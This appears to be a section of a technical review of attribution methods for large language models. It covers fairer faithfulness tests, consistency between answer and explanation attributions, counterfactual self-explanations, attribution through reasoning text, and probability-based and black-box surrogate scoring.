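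Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tried to make the tests fairer. An existing test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its importance score and sets it to zero otherwise. A method with high scores across the board therefore keeps more of the text. On IMDB, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens and most gradient methods about 20, so random scores looked more faithful than gradients on the test's measure of sufficiency. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text:

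average of (score_i)^α = π

where π is the share to keep. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

With this correction, the gradient methods beat random scores on sufficiency for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but performed about equally well. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on one model and between 0.45 and 0.47 on the other. Attention from the last layer scored within about 0.01 of them. The results were worse on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the top tokens. For review sentences from SST2, random scores beat all three gradient methods on both models.

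Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness, but it did worse than random scores on SST2 with one of the models. Most methods did better than random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. This could mean the models need a lot of context to do the task, or that the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

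### Using gradients to check what a model says

Admoni and colleagues scored each word of a multiple-choice question for its effect on a model's answer and for its effect on the explanation the model wrote afterwards, then compared the two sets of scores. The scores should be similar if the explanation describes the basis of the answer.

How closely the token scores for a model's answer match those for its explanation depends on the scoring method. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.42 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with LIME. But their cosine similarity with integrated gradients was only 0.02. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so the tokens that mattered most were probably different for the answer and the explanation.

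Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations whose scores matched those of the answer. The improvement carried over to other datasets but not to the other scoring method. A model trained for consistency under LIME was no more consistent under integrated gradients, so it is doubtful that either measure captures consistency in general.

One can also check a self-explanation without importance scores by asking the model to edit the text so that its answer would change, then running it on the edited version. Randl and colleagues found that the two larger models succeeded on about 95% of the film reviews but at most 41% of the food recalls. In the failed edits, the models had found the right word but not made a valid change to it. The Gemma models often just put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama 3 replaced it with "e. coli", which is the same type of hazard. Randl, Pavlopoulos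 and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the study to a third task and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They solved the problem by generating several versions and keeping one that worked, which was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes, and that the words they change are closer to the ones people mark. Prompting a model to base its edits on a list of reasons made the edits look more human, but they changed the answer less often. Prompts can evidently make explanations more plausible but less faithful.

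### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, which creates a new problem for gradients. For example, a model might write that the reviewer found the film slow but wonderful, so the review is positive, and then answer "positive". The reasoning is part of the input for the answer token, so the gradient may assign much of the importance to the word "positive" in the model's own text and little to the review.

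Such a score can be correct and still miss most of the review's influence on the answer, because the review also shaped the reasoning. An ordinary gradient can't measure this indirect influence, since each token of the reasoning is a discrete choice and can't be differentiated. Researchers can score the reasoning and the review in separate steps, or change a word in the review and let the model reason again from the start. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses the scoring of reasoning, which it calls thought attribution. Its method learns from a model's attention weights which parts of the earlier reasoning influenced what came next.

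### Scoring a prompt without gradients

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use only the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens. The score of a prompt token is

A = log [ p(response | whole prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator treats the word as unknown by averaging the label's probability over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how likely the model considers each one there, rather than by deleting the word. For "wonderful", the average would include "great", "dull" and thousands of others. If "positive" had a probability of 0.97 with the actual word and 0.75 on average, the score would be about 0.26.

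This avoids setting embeddings to zero, and it should also give most formatting tokens scores close to zero, because where the template leaves only one likely token, the average is almost the same as the actual probability. For the same reason, a highly predictable word will score low even if the model relies on it. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because the average has one term for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models on only seven prompts, and they present the scores as a description of the model's probabilities, not of how it reaches a decision.

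When a company provides only the text of the answers, even this is impossible. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use examples of the closed model's behaviour to train a second network to score how well a response fits a prompt. A third network then learns to select the sentences of the prompt that best account for a given part of the response. They reject self-explanations as circular, because the model being checked also writes the explanation. But their own method learns which prompts and responses go together, which, as they acknowledge, does not show what caused the response. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, the second network could learn to associate his name with positive reviews whether or not the closed model does.
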